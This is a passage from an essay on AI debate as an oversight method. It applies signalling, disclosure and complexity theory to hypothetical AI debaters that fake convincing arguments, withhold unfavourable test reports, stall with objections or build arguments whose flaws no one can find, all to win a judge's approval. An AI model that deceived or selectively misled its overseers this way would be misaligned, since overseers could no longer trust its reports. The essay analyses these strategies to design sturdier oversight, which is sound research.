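The outcome changes abruptly when the share of true claims passes one half. If 45 claims in 100 are true and faking costs 2, then 45 of the 55 false claims come with a case, and the judge accepts 9 of those 45. If 55 claims are true, the judge accepts all 45 false ones. More lies can therefore succeed when more of the claims are true, because the judge has less reason to be suspicious.

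Pooling also arises when faking doesn't reduce the faker's payoff. With fewer than half of the claims true and $k_F = 0$, the formula gives $r = 0$, so the judge accepts nothing. *The Signaler-Responder Game* (2024) shows similar outcomes with two simple learning programs. One plays a caller that may need help and loses nothing by calling for it. The other plays a responder that decides whether to make a trip that lowers its own payoff. The caller ended up splitting evenly between calling only when in need and always calling. The responder stopped coming when it lost more from the trip than a useful visit was worth. It also stopped when the loss was smaller but the caller was in need only 10 per cent of the time. When the loss was small and need was frequent, it always came.

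When fewer than half of the claims are true, the hybrid equilibrium exists alongside the pooling equilibrium in which nobody makes a case, so the payoffs alone don't determine which one a population will reach.

### Mimics prosper while they are rare

A similar situation in biology is Batesian mimicry, which the naturalist Henry Walter Bates described in butterflies in 1862. A harmless species evolves the warning pattern of a poisonous one, and predators that have learned to avoid the pattern leave both alone. When mimics are rare, nearly every insect with the pattern is poisonous, so a predator does well to avoid them all. Each additional mimic makes the pattern less reliable as a warning, which harms the other mimics as well as the poisonous species. Biologists call this frequency dependence, meaning that the benefit of a strategy depends on how many others use it.

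Suppose a bird gains 1 from eating an edible insect and loses 4 from eating a poisonous one. On average, the bird gains from attacking striped insects only if more than 80 per cent are edible, so each poisonous insect can protect up to four mimics. If the poison were milder and the bird lost only 1, each could protect just one. A judge who badly wants to avoid rejecting a true claim, such as a warning about a dangerous drug, will likewise accept such claims even when many are false.

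The white-necked jacobin, a hummingbird, may be an example of such a balance within a single species. Some females have the bright colours of males, and other hummingbirds attack these females less and let them reach more nectar. *Cloaked in Color* (Johndrow, 2025) reports on a game-theoretic model that explains this as a hybrid equilibrium. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, one of the researchers, points out that if all females looked like males, other hummingbirds would no longer believe the colours.

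Frequency dependence limits deception only if the judge learns how common mimics have become. A bird can learn this by biting a few striped insects. A manager who accepts a broken patch may hear of the mistake only after an attack, or never. Suppose errors come to light with probability $f$, and the manager counts every other accepted claim as a success. The apparent successes and failures then balance when

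$$a = \frac{\pi}{(1-\pi)(2f-1)}.$$

When a quarter of claims are true and every error is discovered, a third of false senders fake, as before. That share rises to 56 per cent if only 80 per cent of errors are discovered. If two thirds or fewer are discovered, all false senders can fake without giving the manager a reason to become less trusting.

### Honest on average

The hybrid calculation assumes that faking is equally hard for every false sender. In practice, some false claims are much easier to argue for than others, perhaps because the flaw is hard to find or because the judge already believes the conclusion. A signal can then be mostly honest and very useful to the judge while a few senders always exploit it.

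Suppose again that 25 claims in 100 are true and approval is worth 10. Of the 75 senders with false claims, 5 can fake a convincing case at a cost of 2, and the other 70 at a cost of 12. The judge accepts every convincing case, the 5 always fake and the 70 never do. The judge therefore sees 30 convincing cases, 25 of them for true claims, and gets 95 of the 100 verdicts right. Nobody gains by changing strategy, so the deception persists. It would start to undermine the judge's trust only if more than 25 senders could gain by faking.

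In 1993, Rufus Johnstone and Alan Grafen argued more generally that signals need only be honest on average, although Grafen's own model had supported the handicap principle. If signallers use several strategies at equilibrium, the principle can't rule out some dishonesty, and Johnstone and Grafen concluded that perfect honesty will almost never occur. So the occasional successful lie isn't evidence that a signalling system is breaking down, and a system that is reliable overall may still be unreliable on claims that are easy to fake.

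### Why a stable equilibrium may never be reached

An equilibrium describes a state that would persist if a population were in it. Whether selection would take the population there is a separate question, and Huttegger and Zollman argue that biologists need to model the process of evolution to answer it. The usual tool is replicator dynamics, the equation introduced earlier, in which strategies that beat the average spread. With a population of senders and a population of judges, each side's payoffs depend on what the other side is doing. For the hybrid game, leaving out constants that affect only the speed,

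$$\dot a = a(1-a)(br - k_F), \qquad \dot r = r(1-r)\bigl(\pi - (1-\pi)a\bigr).$$

The first equation means that faking spreads while it benefits the faker, which happens when $r$ is above 0.2 in the example. The second means that trust spreads while most convincing cases are true, which happens when $a$ is below 1/3.

Starting from $a = 0.1$ and $r = 0.5$, both faking and trust increase. Once more than a third of false senders fake, trusting judges do worse than sceptical ones and trust declines. Faking keeps spreading until $r$ falls below 0.2, and then it declines too. When fewer than a third fake, trust starts to recover, and the population returns to where it began. It circles the hybrid equilibrium without reaching it, but the averages of $a$ and $r$ over each cycle equal their equilibrium values. The log-odds of faking, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, change at the rate $10r - 2$ and return to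 their starting value after each cycle, so $r$ averages 0.2. By the same reasoning, $a$ averages 1/3.

*When Less is More* (2025) describes the same kind of endless cycle in a simpler game, with liars and truth-tellers on one side and believers and sceptics on the other. A snapshot of such a population could be misleading, because deception might look rare just before it spreads, or trust might look low just before it recovers.

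Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014), in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, report that a small rate of mutation, in which some individuals switch to a random strategy, turns the circles into a spiral that ends very close to the hybrid equilibrium. But real populations are finite and subject to chance. Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2024), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, simulated individual animals and found that populations moved towards hybrid equilibria but then often fluctuated drastically around the predicted values.

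### Why full honesty is hard to reach

*Between cheap and costly signals* (Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger, 2013) proposes partial honesty as an alternative to the handicap principle that doesn't require signals to cost much. In its account of begging, hungry chicks always beg and well-fed chicks sometimes do. Parents sometimes feed a chick that begs and never feed one that doesn't. Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game* (2013) explains that this addresses two problems with the handicap principle. The principle implies that begging should be costly, but in most bird species it is cheap. And where a signal is costly enough to keep everyone honest, both sides may be worse off than if it had never evolved, which makes it hard to see how it got started. The partly honest equilibrium exists with cheap signals, and simulated populations can reach it.

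Wagner's job market shows why the starting point matters. Less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2. Education costs a less able worker $e$ and an able worker half as much. Employers either pay everyone the same average wage or pay according to education. If $e$ is between 1 and 2, the two stable outcomes are a separating equilibrium and a pooling equilibrium in which nobody gets an education. If $e$ is below 1, the hybrid equilibrium replaces the separating one.

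Wagner then asked which starting mixtures of strategies lead to which outcome. The set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium is its *basin of attraction*, and for the separating equilibrium it was often very small. This is because an able worker gains from education only if more than a share $e/2$ of employers reward it. That threshold is four employers in five when $e = 1.6$ and one in five when $e = 0.4$. A signal costly enough to deter all fakers is also costly for honest senders, who stop sending it if too few judges respond.

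In a larger version of the game, workers could choose between a cheap education, which led to a hybrid equilibrium, and an expensive one, which led to full separation. Wagner set the cost of the expensive one at 1.025, barely above the minimum needed for separation. Even so, whatever the cheap one cost, more starting points led to the hybrid equilibrium or to cycles around it than to separation. Many others led to no communication.

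Kane and Zollman found much the same in the Sir Philip Sidney game, the biologists' standard model of a child begging from a parent. They drew 1,000 sets of payoffs at random, each allowing both full honesty with a high-cost signal and partial honesty, the hybrid equilibrium, with a low-cost one. In the vast majority, the hybrid equilibrium was the more likely outcome. Full honesty did better only when both signals cost very little. Hybrid equilibria were themselves hard to reach when the low-cost signal cost almost nothing. By the formula $r = k_F/b$, the judge then accepts almost no cases, so the hybrid equilibrium is hard to distinguish from the one in which the judge ignores everyone.

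These results depend on how the players learn. Jacobsen and colleagues modelled a job market whose participants have limited memories. In the long run it settled almost entirely on full separation, with able workers signalling only as much as needed to stop less able workers from copying them. Learning can even sustain honesty where no equilibrium does. Huttegger and colleagues describe a game with free signals in which the sender always wants the same response, so signals reveal nothing at equilibrium. Yet a small population with rare mutations spent 57 per cent of its time signalling perfectly. Moving from no communication to honest communication brought a larger gain than moving from honesty to deception, so it happened more readily. The effect shrinks as the population grows. It also relies on each individual being a sender at some times and a receiver at others, so that everyone benefits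 from honesty, whereas a debater rewarded only for winning does not.

### What carries over to gradient training

The replicator equation also describes an idealised form of reward-driven training. Huttegger and colleagues derive a version of it from a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which a player repeats an action more often the more reward it has brought. We can therefore reasonably expect some of the same effects when developers train a debater by gradient descent. In particular, the result may depend on where training starts.

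The largest difference is that a judge with fixed parameters doesn't adjust, so the equation for $r$ no longer applies. If approval is worth 10 and faking subtracts 2, a judge that accepts half of all convincing cases makes faking worth 3 on average, however many false claims use it. Faking then spreads until every false claim comes with a convincing case. If the judge accepted only one convincing case in ten, faking would lose 1 on average and die out, but so many true claims would also fail that the verdicts would be of little use.

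Retraining the judge between rounds restores some of the balance. But the judge would improve only if someone identified its wrong verdicts, and the calculation with undiscovered errors suggests that they might have to identify most of them. Debaters would also have time to exploit the judge before each retraining, so the swings could be large.

The sizes of the basins don't translate directly into probabilities for AI training. Wagner, like Kane and Zollman, gave every starting mixture the same weight, but a debater starts as a language model trained on human writing, and its judge already finds some kinds of argument convincing. This starting point may favour honesty or mimicry. The learning method matters too. *Maynard Smith revisited* trained reinforcement-learning agents on the Sir Philip Sidney game, and within a certain range of payoffs, most runs ended with the parent giving up the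 food without any signal.

A model also differs from a population in that all its strategies share the same parameters. In the replicator equation, a rise in one strategy's share doesn't change what another strategy costs. But in a model, if practice makes false cases easier to produce, as suggested earlier, $k_F$ will fall during training. In the example, $k_F$ starts at 2 and a true case costs 1. If $k_F$ fell to 0.5, false senders would break even when the judge accepted only one case in twenty. At that rate, true senders would gain only 0.5 on average from a case that costs 1, so they would stop making cases. The hybrid equilibrium would then disappear, because a false case would cost less than a true one.

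## Theory of evidence: debaters who cannot lie but choose what to show

In the digit game, the dishonest side sometimes won by choosing which genuine pixels to show. Economists study this problem in *disclosure games*, where the sender can show or withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Because these games rule out lying, they show how far true statements alone can mislead a judge.

### Why silence can give everything away

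Suppose a security patch has quality 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely, and an outside laboratory has tested it. The AI system that wrote the patch can show the manager the test report or withhold it, but cannot alter it. The system's goal is to make the manager's estimate of the quality as high as possible.

If the manager inferred nothing from a missing report, they would estimate the patch's quality as the average, 2. A system with a patch of quality 3 would then do better to show its report. Only patches of quality 1 or 2 would come without one, and a manager who realised this would lower the estimate for them to 1.5. A system with a patch of quality 2 would then also gain by showing its report. Only patches of quality 1 would still come without a report, so the manager would know the quality of every patch. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

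Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and the seller can be vague about the number but can't lie. If the seller says "there are at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst quality that fits the seller's statement, so the seller might as well tell them everything. This holds even if the seller is a monopolist that the buyers will never deal with again.

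Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything he leaves out is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Both results depend on statements that someone can check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. That claim is too vague to check, and a patient might need four years of medical school to understand an explanation of the doctor's research.

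Grossman shows that a warranty can substitute for proof when sellers can't prove quality directly. Few buyers can judge how well a car is built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, and buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than a full warranty. The equivalent for a patch would be to take back the system's reward if an attacker later got through.

### When silence stays ambiguous

Unravelling can stop partway if showing evidence reduces a debater's payoff. Suppose showing the test report reduces the system's payoff by 0.6, in the same units as the manager's estimate. A system with a patch of quality 3 still shows its report, because 2.4 is better than the 2 it would get by staying silent. The manager's estimate for a silent system then falls to 1.5. A system with a patch of quality 2 would get only 1.4 by showing its report, so it stays silent, and the manager can't tell its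 patch from the worst one. A limit on the length of a debate has a similar effect, since each piece of evidence a debater shows takes the place of another.

Silence is also harder to read if the sender may have nothing to show. Suppose the laboratory tests only half of all patches, and the manager can't tell which. Systems with good or middling reports show them, and systems with bad reports hide among those that never had one. The manager's best estimate on seeing no report is

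$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac16 \times 1}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac16} = 1.75.$$

The manager therefore values a patch that the laboratory found to be a 1 at 1.75, even though the manager reasons perfectly. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) studies an agent in this position who also chooses which project to undertake. In the patch example, being able to hide bad results makes gambling attractive. A patch certain to have quality 2 earns the system 1.875 on average. A patch equally likely to turn out a 1 or a 3 earns about 2.06, because the system shows the good result and hides the bad one.

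Unravelling fails most simply when the judge is naive. If the manager keeps estimating the quality at 2 when no report arrives, every system with a patch of quality 1 stays silent and benefits. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist whose product may have harmful effects that some consumers have never thought about. The larger the share of such consumers, the less likely the firm is to disclose. An AI judge that has never learned to ask for a test report is like one of these consumers, so a debater loses nothing by leaving the report out.

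### What an opponent adds

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) tests the common assumption that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts, using a model with verifiable evidence. In the model, a sophisticated judge who knows what evidence matters and what the parties want may not need competition, because the judge's scepticism makes even a single party disclose everything. If the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the judge's need for scepticism and prior knowledge.

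In the patch example, a naive manager gains nothing from a second system that also wants the patch accepted, since both would hide a bad report. A second system that has the same report but wants the patch rejected will show it whenever the patch's quality is below the manager's estimate. The manager doesn't have to infer anything from silence, or even know that the laboratory exists. AI debate relies on the same mechanism, which works only if both debaters have the evidence and room to present it.

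Even debaters with opposed interests may both stay silent if a compromise is available. In *Optimal Institutions for Majoritarian Debate*, Hafer and Landa (2015) imagine senators choosing a tax rate of 18, 25 or 38 per cent. One speaker wants a high rate and the other a low one, and neither knows which way a new argument would move the senators. If the only debate comes before the first vote, both speakers may prefer the safe middle rate to a gamble between the extremes, so neither makes the argument. Hafer and Landa prove that when there are only two options, debate reveals everything that could matter. The lack of a middle option is therefore an advantage of win-or-lose debate.

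According to Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, adding a second sender can leave the judge worse off when disclosure is costly. A sender who knows the truth expects the other's evidence to move the judge towards the truth, and so has less reason to show its own. If hiding or falsifying evidence is costly instead, the effect reverses, and each sender reveals more when the other does.

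Selective disclosure can benefit the receiver as well as the sender. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) describes firms and political campaigns that learn what a particular person cares about and choose what to disclose accordingly. Whether both sides benefit depends partly on how much the senders compete and how wary the receivers are.

So far, showing the evidence has settled the question completely, but much weaker evidence may be enough. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) looked for ways for a judge to infer the full truth even when the judge knows little about the speakers' aims or strategies. They found that "surprisingly little provability" is needed if the judge knows only that the speakers want different decisions, because someone will then have an incentive to correct any mistake.

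Suppose an advocate who wants the patch accepted has to state its quality, and a critic who wants it rejected may reply with evidence. The manager believes the advocate unless the critic refutes the claim, in which case the manager assumes quality 1. An advocate who claims a 3 for a patch of quality 2 will lose if the critic can show one failed test that a 3 would have passed, even if nobody can prove that the patch is a 2. *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (Lipman and Seppi, 1992), an earlier version of this work, lists trials, lobbying and political debates among the situations it covers.

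The manager's rule works only if the critic can refute every exaggeration the advocate might try. A long argument can contain a flaw that neither the critic nor the manager can find, so some proposed debate formats break such arguments into parts.

### A judge with room for two reviews

Even when both debaters know everything, the judge may not have time to hear it all. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2000) worked out how well a judge can do under that limit.

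Their model fits the patch example if five equally reliable reviewers have each written a review that favours accepting or rejecting the patch. There are 32 possible combinations of reviews, and each review is equally likely to go either way. The right verdict is the one most reviews favour. The advocate and the critic have read all five, but neither can fake a review or show one that hurts its own case. The manager has read none and can look at only two.

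With room for three reviews, the manager could ask the advocate for three favourable ones. When there is room for only two, every procedure gives the wrong verdict for some of the 32 combinations, and Glazer and Rubinstein counted how many.

If only the advocate speaks, the manager should accept the patch only when the advocate shows two favourable reviews from the group 1, 2 and 3, or from the group 4 and 5. An advocate with three favourable reviews always has two in the same group, so the manager never rejects a good patch. The manager wrongly accepts a bad patch in four of the ten combinations with exactly two favourable reviews, whereas accepting any two favourable reviews would be wrong in all ten. No rule for a single speaker does better.

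If the debaters each show one review at the same moment, neither can respond to the other, and the minimum is five mistakes. Under the best rule Glazer and Rubinstein give, each side wins half the time in ten combinations.

If they speak in turn, the minimum falls to three. One rule that achieves it specifies which replies count.

| Advocate's opening review | Winning replies for the critic | Reviews that must all be favourable for this opening to win |
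|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | only review 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Review 2 | review 3 or review 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| Review 3 | only review 4 | 3 and 4 |
| Review 4 | review 2 or review 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| Review 5 | review 1 or review 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

An advocate who shows review 1 wins exactly when review 2 is also favourable, because the critic can answer only by showing an unfavourable review 2. The manager therefore learns about review 2 even when nobody shows it. The rule wrongly accepts the patch if only reviews 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, are favourable. It wrongly rejects the patch if only 1, 3 and 5 are favourable, because the critic then has an answer to each of them. The verdict is right in the other 29 combinations.

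### Why the best judge reads more into a reply

Unless all five reviews agree, which happens in only two combinations, a manager who took the two reviews at face value would see one in favour and one against, and would have to toss a coin. This manager would make 15 mistakes on average, compared with 16 for a manager who tossed a coin without hearing anyone, and three for a manager who used the reply rule with the same evidence.

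The two replies carry equally good evidence, but the manager should treat them very differently because they imply different things about the hidden reviews. Suppose the advocate shows review 1 and the critic answers with review 3. Under the rule, the critic would have won by showing review 2, so review 2 evidently favours the patch. With reviews 1 and 2 in favour and review 3 against, the patch has a 75 per cent chance of deserving acceptance. If the critic answers with review 2 instead, the chance is only 20 per cent. That figure also reflects that the advocate would have opened with a different review if the critic couldn't have answered it.

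Oddly, this means that two arguments can each be an inadequate answer to the other. The advocate wins if he shows review 1 and the critic answers with 3, or if he shows 3 and the critic answers with 1. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every optimal rule has this feature.

They suggest that people's instincts about debate may follow a similar logic. When they asked students to counter an expert's report on Tuesday's television programmes, 69 per cent preferred Wednesday's report to an equally favourable one for Thursday. Skipping Wednesday would seem to concede that its report favoured the other side.

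A rule is useful only if the judge will follow it. *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* (Glazer and Rubinstein), a later account of the model, shows that the three-mistake rule can be an equilibrium in which the manager has no reason to abandon it after hearing the arguments. But the same game has another equilibrium that seems more natural and results in seven mistakes. In it, each debater goes down the list in order and shows the next review that helps, and the manager assumes that any review a debater skipped favours the other side.

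The three-mistake rule is also hard to put into words. Suppose reviews 1, 2 and 3 come from employees and reviews 4 and 5 from outsiders, and the manager can only use rules stated in terms of this difference. The best rule for replies requires the critic to answer each review with one from the same group, and the manager makes seven mistakes under it. The manager would make only four by hearing the advocate alone and asking for two reviews from the same group. In this model, debate beats a single speaker only if the judge can apply a rule that few people would think of.

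Letting the debaters make different kinds of statement reduces mistakes more than refining the rule does. Glazer and Rubinstein mention a procedure in which the advocate names three reviews that he claims favour the patch, and the critic wins only by showing that one of them doesn't. This procedure never leads to a wrong decision, even though the manager checks at most one review. The rule is easy to state, and the manager needn't infer anything from the debaters' choices. The advocate can make a false claim, but the critic can always expose it.

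Glazer and Rubinstein also give a rule under which the right side always wins, provided the advocate may open by admitting that a particular review is unfavourable. For example, if reviews 1, 2 and 4 are favourable, the advocate concedes review 5, and the critic can then win only by showing that review 1, 2 or 4 is unfavourable. This supports the earlier argument for rewarding debaters who concede, although here the concession helps the advocate win.

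### Feature debates

Kovařík and Carey built a model closer to AI debate. A possible world is a long list of *features*, such as whether a patch blocks the first attack and whether it blocks the second. The question has a true answer between 0 and 1 that depends on some of these features. Each debater knows the whole list and states an answer. They then take turns revealing features, $N$ each. The judge starts with correct beliefs about how common each kind of world is, updates them on the $2N$ revealed features, and estimates the answer. A debater's score is the distance from the judge's estimate to its opponent's answer, minus the distance from the estimate to its own answer.

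Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters reveal features truthfully because, as in the cat-or-dog game, the opponent could expose any lie.

If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, debate always produces the truth at equilibrium. Either debater alone can reveal every relevant feature, so the opponent can't prevent the judge from learning the answer, and both debaters do best by stating it at the start.

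The guarantee disappears when there is one more relevant feature. Suppose a patch is secure only if it blocks four attacks, and each debater has three turns. The patch blocks all four, but the advocate can show only three, and the critic uses its turns on irrelevant facts. If the judge initially gave each attack an even chance of succeeding, the judge's estimate that the patch is secure ends at 0.5, when the true answer is 1. If the judge thought that only one patch in a hundred blocks any given attack, the estimate ends at 0.01. Kovařík and Carey show that in the worst case the error can be 1, the largest possible. In their example, each feature can take any value from 0 to 1, and the question is whether all $N+1$ of them equal exactly 1. The judge gives this a probability of 0 until the last feature appears.

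A judge with accurate beliefs would rarely meet such a case. If a patch really has a one-in-a-hundred chance of blocking each attack, and the attacks are independent, only one patch in a hundred million blocks all four. But Kovařík and Carey warn that a biased judge could make such failures common. A judge who wrongly believed that most attacks succeed would regularly reject good patches.

### Three kinds of hard question

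The patch with four attacks is what Kovařík and Carey call an unfair question, where one side needs a longer case than the other. The honest advocate has to show that the patch blocks each attack, while the critic only has to avoid helping.

Other questions stay uncertain until the judge has seen all the evidence. Imagine a light controlled by several switches, which is on if an odd number of them are up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the judge's estimate of the probability that the light is on stays at 0.5 until the judge has seen every switch, because any hidden switch could change the answer. With four switches and three turns each, either debater can keep the estimate at 0.5 by refusing to reveal any switches. The best opening answer is then 0.5, which is always off by 0.5 because the light is either on or off.

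A judge with mistaken beliefs about the switches can also swing confidently between opposite answers to the same question. Suppose the judge believes that only one switch in a hundred is up, but all 15 are up. After seeing an odd number of switches, the judge expects the rest to be down and concludes that the light is probably on. Seeing one more switch reverses this conclusion. If each debater has five turns, at least five switches stay hidden, and the judge is left about 95 per cent sure of whatever answer the last speaker wanted.

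A dishonest critic can stall by raising objections that are quick to make and slow to answer. Suppose a patch may contain a rare bug, and an equally rare safeguard makes the bug harmless. At first the judge gives little thought to either. When the critic points out the bug, the judge's estimate of the patch drops sharply, and the advocate has to use a turn to show the safeguard. If the safeguard has five parts, answering that one objection takes five turns. The critic can keep raising such objections until the advocate has no turns left for the main question.

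### Independent evidence and the last word

Debate does better when each argument is a separate piece of evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of buying a car. If the arguments are statistically independent given the answer, their strengths simply add. Measure strength so that each unit doubles the odds, and let the judge start at even odds. Then

$$\log_2 \frac{P}{1-P} = E_{\text{for}} - E_{\text{against}},$$

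where $P$ is the judge's probability for the claim and each $E$ is the total strength that one side has shown. Each debater does best to use its strongest arguments, and the order of speaking makes no difference.

Suppose the advocate has one argument of strength 4 and three of strength 1, while the critic has four of strength 2. All the evidence together favours the critic by 8 to 7.

| Rounds | Advocate has shown | Critic has shown | Judge's probability for the claim |
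|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 67% |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 33% |

A short debate favours the side with one striking argument over the side with many moderate ones. The judge's error after any round depends on the difference in strength between the two sides' unused arguments, so it's small if those arguments are weak or evenly matched.

The judge can sometimes stop early. Suppose debaters present their strongest arguments first, and one debater trails by 5 units with two turns left. If that debater's last argument had strength 2, the remaining two can add at most 4, which isn't enough to catch up.

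Kovařík and Carey prove a similar guarantee for questions where successive features matter less and less. If each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, the error after $N$ rounds is at most $L/2^{\lfloor\sqrt N\rfloor}$, where $L$ measures how much the answer can vary between worlds. After nine rounds, when the judge is still far from having seen everything, the error is at most $L/8$.

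A developer usually can't tell which kind of question a debate is about. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether speaking last makes a difference. A developer can do this without knowing the right answer, by repeating the debate with the order reversed. If the judge's estimate would be 0.2 when one debater speaks last and 0.8 when the other does, both numbers and everything between them are optimal answers. Whatever the truth is, at least one of those answers is wrong by at least half the gap, which here is 0.3.

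An advantage to the last speaker suggests that a debate is failing, but the lack of one does not show that the debate is working. The patch debate and the debate with evenly balanced switches both fail badly without one. In the patch debate the estimate ends at 0.5 or 0.01 whoever speaks last, and with balanced switches it always stays at 0.5. Kovařík and Carey add that real debates may instead favour the first speaker, who can frame the question.

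### How much a sceptical judge would repair

The judge in feature debates, like the digit classifier, treats each feature as if nobody had chosen it. Unravelling and the five-review game both suggest that this naivety may cause many of the failures, and a less naive judge would avoid some of them.

In the example of the patch that blocks every attack, the critic knows all the features and wants a rejection, so it would show a successful attack if there were one. The naive judge was almost certain that the patch was insecure even though the critic showed no successful attack. A judge who takes the critic's motive into account accepts the patch unless the critic shows one. This judge always reaches the right verdict, even if each debater gets only one turn and there are a hundred possible attacks.

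Stalling also becomes harder if an objection counts only when the critic shows both the bug and a missing part of the safeguard. A critic with a sound objection then needs two turns, while an honest advocate needs no turns, even if the safeguard has many parts.

Suspicion of the debaters only partly solves the problem with the switches. Suppose one debater argues that the light is on and the other that it's off. If any switches remain hidden at the end, the judge could rule against whoever revealed fewer. With four switches and three turns each, an honest debater reveals a switch on every turn. The judge then sees all four if the opponent reveals even one, and the opponent loses by revealing none. This works as long as the debaters have enough turns between them to reveal every switch. With eight switches and three turns each, both can reveal three and leave two hidden, so the rule can't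 decide between them. Suspicion doesn't help in that case because the problem is the judge's limited attention.

Broader claims might help. Kovařík and Carey think debaters need to be able to make high-level claims and be required to stay consistent with them, which their model doesn't allow. The procedure in which the advocate names three reviews shows how much this could help. With the switches, one debater could state the positions of all eight, and the other could win only by revealing one that the statement got wrong. Anyone arguing for the wrong answer would have to misstate at least one switch, so a single check would settle the debate. The judge could apply this rule, or the requirement to show a missing safeguard, without understanding why it works, because the designer of the debate would have done the strategic reasoning in advance.

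All these repairs assume a critic who can find any flaw that exists. Suppose each of the four attacks has an even chance of working, so one patch in 16 is secure, and the critic finds a working attack in only 90 per cent of the cases where there is one. If the critic shows nothing, the chance that the patch is secure is

$$\frac{1/16}{1/16 + (15/16)\times 0.1} = 0.4.$$

With a critic who succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance that the patch is secure is 0.87. Positive evidence also helps. If the advocate has shown that three attacks fail, and the 90 per cent critic finds nothing wrong with the fourth, the chance rises to 0.91. The naive judge would have put it at 0.5. But a judge who relied on the critic's silence alone, and mistook the 90 per cent critic for a perfect one, would be certain that the patch was secure when it had a 60 per cent chance of being insecure.

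## Proofs about arguments too long for the judge to check

In the five-review game, the manager had to check only the one review the critic disputed. Complexity theorists have proved that the same idea works for arguments far too long for any judge to read. The hard part is making sure an honest critic can find the error.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose Alice claims that a patched program, started from a certain state, will run for a million steps and end in a safe state. Bob disputes this. The manager can check one step of the program but not a million, so Alice has to state exactly what the program's memory will contain halfway through. If her claim about the end is false, she must also be wrong about at least one half of the run. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice states the memory contents at its midpoint, and they continue. After 20 rounds they are arguing about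 a single step, and the manager checks it.

An honest Alice wins whichever half Bob picks, because every midpoint she states is correct. If Alice is dishonest, at least one half contains an error, and Bob can keep picking a half with an error until he reaches a step that is plainly wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) describe this procedure in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and note that many classical proofs use the same idea.

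Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who works in polynomial time can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program with $n$ bits of memory may run for up to $2^n$ steps before it repeats itself, but $n$ rounds of halving reduce a run of that length to one step. A judge who read one written argument, with no second debater, could settle only the problems in NP, those whose "yes" answers have short proofs. Most theorists believe NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

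The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single AI can also convince a judge of any true claim in PSPACE by answering the judge's random questions. But this method needs a precise mathematical definition of everything the judge checks. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the theorem fails when the argument depends on a *black box*, which anyone can query but nobody can look inside. Human judgement is a black box. Competition between two debaters still works with a black box, which is a strong theoretical reason for using two.

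The 2018 result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. To state the midpoint of a run of $2^{100}$ steps, Alice has to know what happens in the first half. A machine performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years for the whole run, although the debate would take only 100 rounds.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a debate the judge must read. Its measure, *debate query complexity*, is the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript that a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict.

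Suppose the answer comes from a circuit of $s$ logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and then the gate's output and two inputs. The total is

$$\log_2 s + 3,$$

or 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates.

The same method can shorten the judge's own work. If the judge follows a fixed procedure, that procedure is also a circuit, so Alice can write out the judge's reasoning and Bob can point to one gate in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that, for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the question. No method can do much better when every bit of the question matters. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits,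 choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than $2^\ell$ different positions across all possible debates, so $\ell$ must be at least $\log_2 n$.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate the figure at about 20 bits for a question of a million bits. The exact number depends on the judge's procedure. If that procedure took $n^2$ gates, their formula would give 43 bits. Either way, most of the bits only tell the judge where to look. For a person, this would be like being given a line number and then making one very easy check.

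The result still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also needs a judge whose reasoning Alice can write out gate by gate, which nobody can do for a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque judges, including large language models, among their open problems.

### When nobody can find the flaw

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described the *obfuscated arguments problem*. When debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw nobody can locate, even if both debaters know that it has one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* explains the problem with an example about prime numbers.

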